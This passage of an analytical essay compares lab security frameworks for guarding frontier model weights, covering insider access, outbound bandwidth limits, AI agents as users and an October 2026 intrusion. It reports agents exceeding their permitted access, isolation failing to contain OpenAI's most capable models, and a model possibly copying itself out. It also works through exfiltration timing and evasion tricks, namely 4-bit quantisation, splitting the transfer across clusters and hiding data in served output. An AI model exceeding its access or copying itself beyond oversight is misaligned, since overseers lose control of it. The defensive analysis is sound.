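ASL-3 has a similar name to RAND's SL3, but the two cover different insiders. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. An engineer with administrator rights on training machines, like those Tian allegedly had at ByteDance, would fall into this group. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees in general.

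Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, links security to a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and since 2025 it has recommended a security level for each. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a new, stricter standard called "Security Level 2+". If the number follows RAND's scale, the standard is between SL2 and SL3.

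OpenAI's most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, came out on 18 November 2026. It deals mainly with containing models during research, staff use and public release, so the controls it describes often serve a different purpose from Anthropic's.

Anthropic employees who need access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews control where the model goes rather than which employees can copy it. RAND's scale first includes approval by several people at SL3, so Google's "2+" standard would not necessarily include it.

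Such a rule fails if an attacker can switch it off or go around it, as at LiteLLM. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

Anthropic's staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic expects this to block less sophisticated malware, but the list might not have stopped the poisoned LiteLLM packages, because an approved copy of Python would have run them. Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code repositories and a cryptographic signature on every change. RAND also recommends that, from SL3 upwards, programs that handle model weights use as little outside code as possible, which would reduce the danger from poisoned packages more directly.

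Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Anthropic's control is aimed at thieves and OpenAI's at the models, but each helps with both. Malware in an offline training job can't easily send data to an attacker, and Anthropic's limit would also apply to a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

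Anthropic gives staff temporary access to model weights for a stated purpose, so fewer people have access at any moment than could request it. RAND's experts disagreed mainly about the larger group, those who could request access. RAND suggests that interfaces can resolve part of that disagreement, because most work with a model doesn't require reading the full weights. A researcher can query, test or fine-tune the model through a service without receiving the file.

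**Outside verification.** Anthropic hired outside auditors to examine the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and says they suggested important improvements. It also holds general security certifications and pays outsiders to attempt break-ins. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company's later policy adds public security goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts will review under certain conditions. According to the analysis of Google DeepMind's framework, the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

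Most outside assessments examine companies' written policies rather than their computer systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 11 companies' policies include protection of model weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly rely on such documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. A good score shows that a company has made clear commitments, but someone has to test its systems to find out whether one employee can still copy the weights alone.

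### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Limits on outgoing traffic take advantage of the size of frontier models, whose weights can fill terabytes. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits a second, copying them takes 8*W*/*r* seconds, because a byte has eight bits. For one terabyte over a connection capped at 10 megabits a second, this gives

8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

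| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer. The October attack on LiteLLM went undetected for 11 days, which would have been enough time to copy the whole terabyte at 10 megabits a second. A thief could avoid attention by using a tenth of the permitted rate and still finish in about three months. The laboratory therefore has to monitor the total amount of data leaving over weeks, as well as sudden peaks.

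A thief can cut the transfer time to 2.3 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse. If ten clusters each hold a copy and each has its own 10-megabit-per-second limit, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the full 16-bit file from each and finish in 22 hours. A limit on the clusters' combined transfer rate would prevent this.

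A low limit on outgoing data is harder to keep when a laboratory serves customers. Ten megabits a second can carry about 200,000 words of plain text each second, at six bytes a word. But a service that sends 50 words a second to each of a million people needs 2.4 gigabits a second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in less than an hour. A laboratory could keep the low limit for training and storage, and let the machines that serve customers send out only text and other expected types of answer. Someone could still hide data in those answers, so RAND's SL4 includes specialised hardware on every external connection.

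RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, both groups may be right, but about different machines. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and planned to lower them until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult. It expects it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

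Even a very low bandwidth limit does little to protect small files. At 10 megabits a second, a 10-gigabyte model could be copied out in just over two hours, and a megabyte of source code in less than a second. A limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out or changing the weights inside the cluster. An attacker with enough control could raise a limit set in software, so RAND calls for hardware to enforce it at SL4.

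### AI agents as users

AI agents now write and run much of the laboratories' code, so they need access to repositories, clusters and sometimes the models themselves. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, acknowledged that agents had exceeded their permitted access in 2026. Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) urged companies to strengthen their operational and identity controls.

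Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why the loss keeps jumping in a training run. If the agent uses her account, it can do everything she can, and the logs show only her name. With a separate identity for each agent and task, the logs show which agent did what, and an administrator can block one agent without locking her out. The logs should also record who started each agent, so that a person remains responsible.

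The agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It needs to read the training code and this run's logs, propose a fix and perhaps start a test on eight GPUs. It doesn't need to read other teams' data, approve its own fix or change the monitoring software. Narrow permissions also help if the agent reads a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions, because the attacker can't use the agent to do anything it isn't permitted to do.

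In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. This saves time, but if another copy of the same model wrote the change, both copies may miss the same mistake. For changes to access rules or to software that handles weights, a person should give the second approval.

Short-lived credentials need stricter settings for agents than for people. A one-hour credential may suit an engineer repairing a machine, but an agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000 in that time. The agent's credential should expire when the task ends and should limit the number of requests, the computing time and the amount of data the agent can read. The program that issues new credentials should run outside the agent's control, so the agent can't renew its own access.

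Agents normally use the internet to install packages and read documentation. A laboratory can prevent them from acting on outside systems by replacing live access with an internal copy of approved packages and web pages. The copy will sometimes be out of date, and someone has to handle requests for additions. A package server or other internal service can also provide an indirect route to the internet, so staff have to test it as carefully as the agent's own machine.

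OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone after finding that isolation did not contain its most capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. It can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry about 44 gigabytes, and one capped at 10 megabits a second could carry about 44 megabytes. The 35 seconds do not include the time the monitoring takes to detect a problem.

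### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents used flaws in business software from other companies, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). They did not attack the systems that hold the model weights.

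The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says its agents reached salary records and internal messages, and that its researchers followed the accepted standards for such work. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Abdullahi (2026) covers the dispute in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Anthropic also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had closed off the access the same day.

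Anthropic says the intruders did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. This is consistent with its business systems being separate from its models, but it is weak evidence that the controls on weights work, since Cathedral's published route did not pass through those controls. The controls described in ASL-3 also do little to protect a sales database that another company's software manages.

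Business data can still help someone steal the weights. Personnel records and messages may show who has access, who is unhappy with their pay and which projects are worth stealing. RAND lists suppliers with access to a company's information as a possible route for theft, and at SL3 it expects their security to match the laboratory's own. A laboratory could ask each supplier for evidence that it meets this standard, keep as little data as possible in the supplier's software, and ban credentials and technical details from ordinary messages.

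### State attackers and the cost of stricter limits

Anthropic says ASL-3 is not designed to stop states that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with similar abilities. It argued in 2025 that models at this level would not make such attackers much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for weapons, since a capable state already has its own experts, but less convincing for theft in general, because a state may want the weights to save years of research or run the model without restrictions. The argument has also weakened as models have become better at hacking.

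The main argument against stricter limits is that they would slow research. RAND accepts that SL4 would reduce productivity much more than the lower levels, and that parts of SL5 could take years to build. Some researchers need to examine weights directly, and waiting for supervised access to an isolated room would make quick experiments impossible. A laboratory that was alone in adopting such limits might also fall behind less careful competitors, and a less secure laboratory would then hold the most capable model. If the sceptics among RAND's experts are right, a determined state would get the weights even with these limits in place.

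Weak controls can also slow research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 while it improved its safeguards. It had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Building controls early is likely to cost less than an unplanned halt. Spending on security has also been modest so far, given the stakes. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had expected to need.

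Stricter limits are much easier to justify for the few systems that hold the complete weights of the best models than for every researcher and every small experiment. Most researchers can use a model without copying it, so confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing traffic would leave their daily work unchanged. Laboratories should start on these measures early, since a data centre is difficult to change once it is running.

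Defence against the most capable states probably requires government help, as RAND concluded in 2024. OpenAI now wants governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control. A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and inspectors could check whether companies had actually put their documented controls in place.
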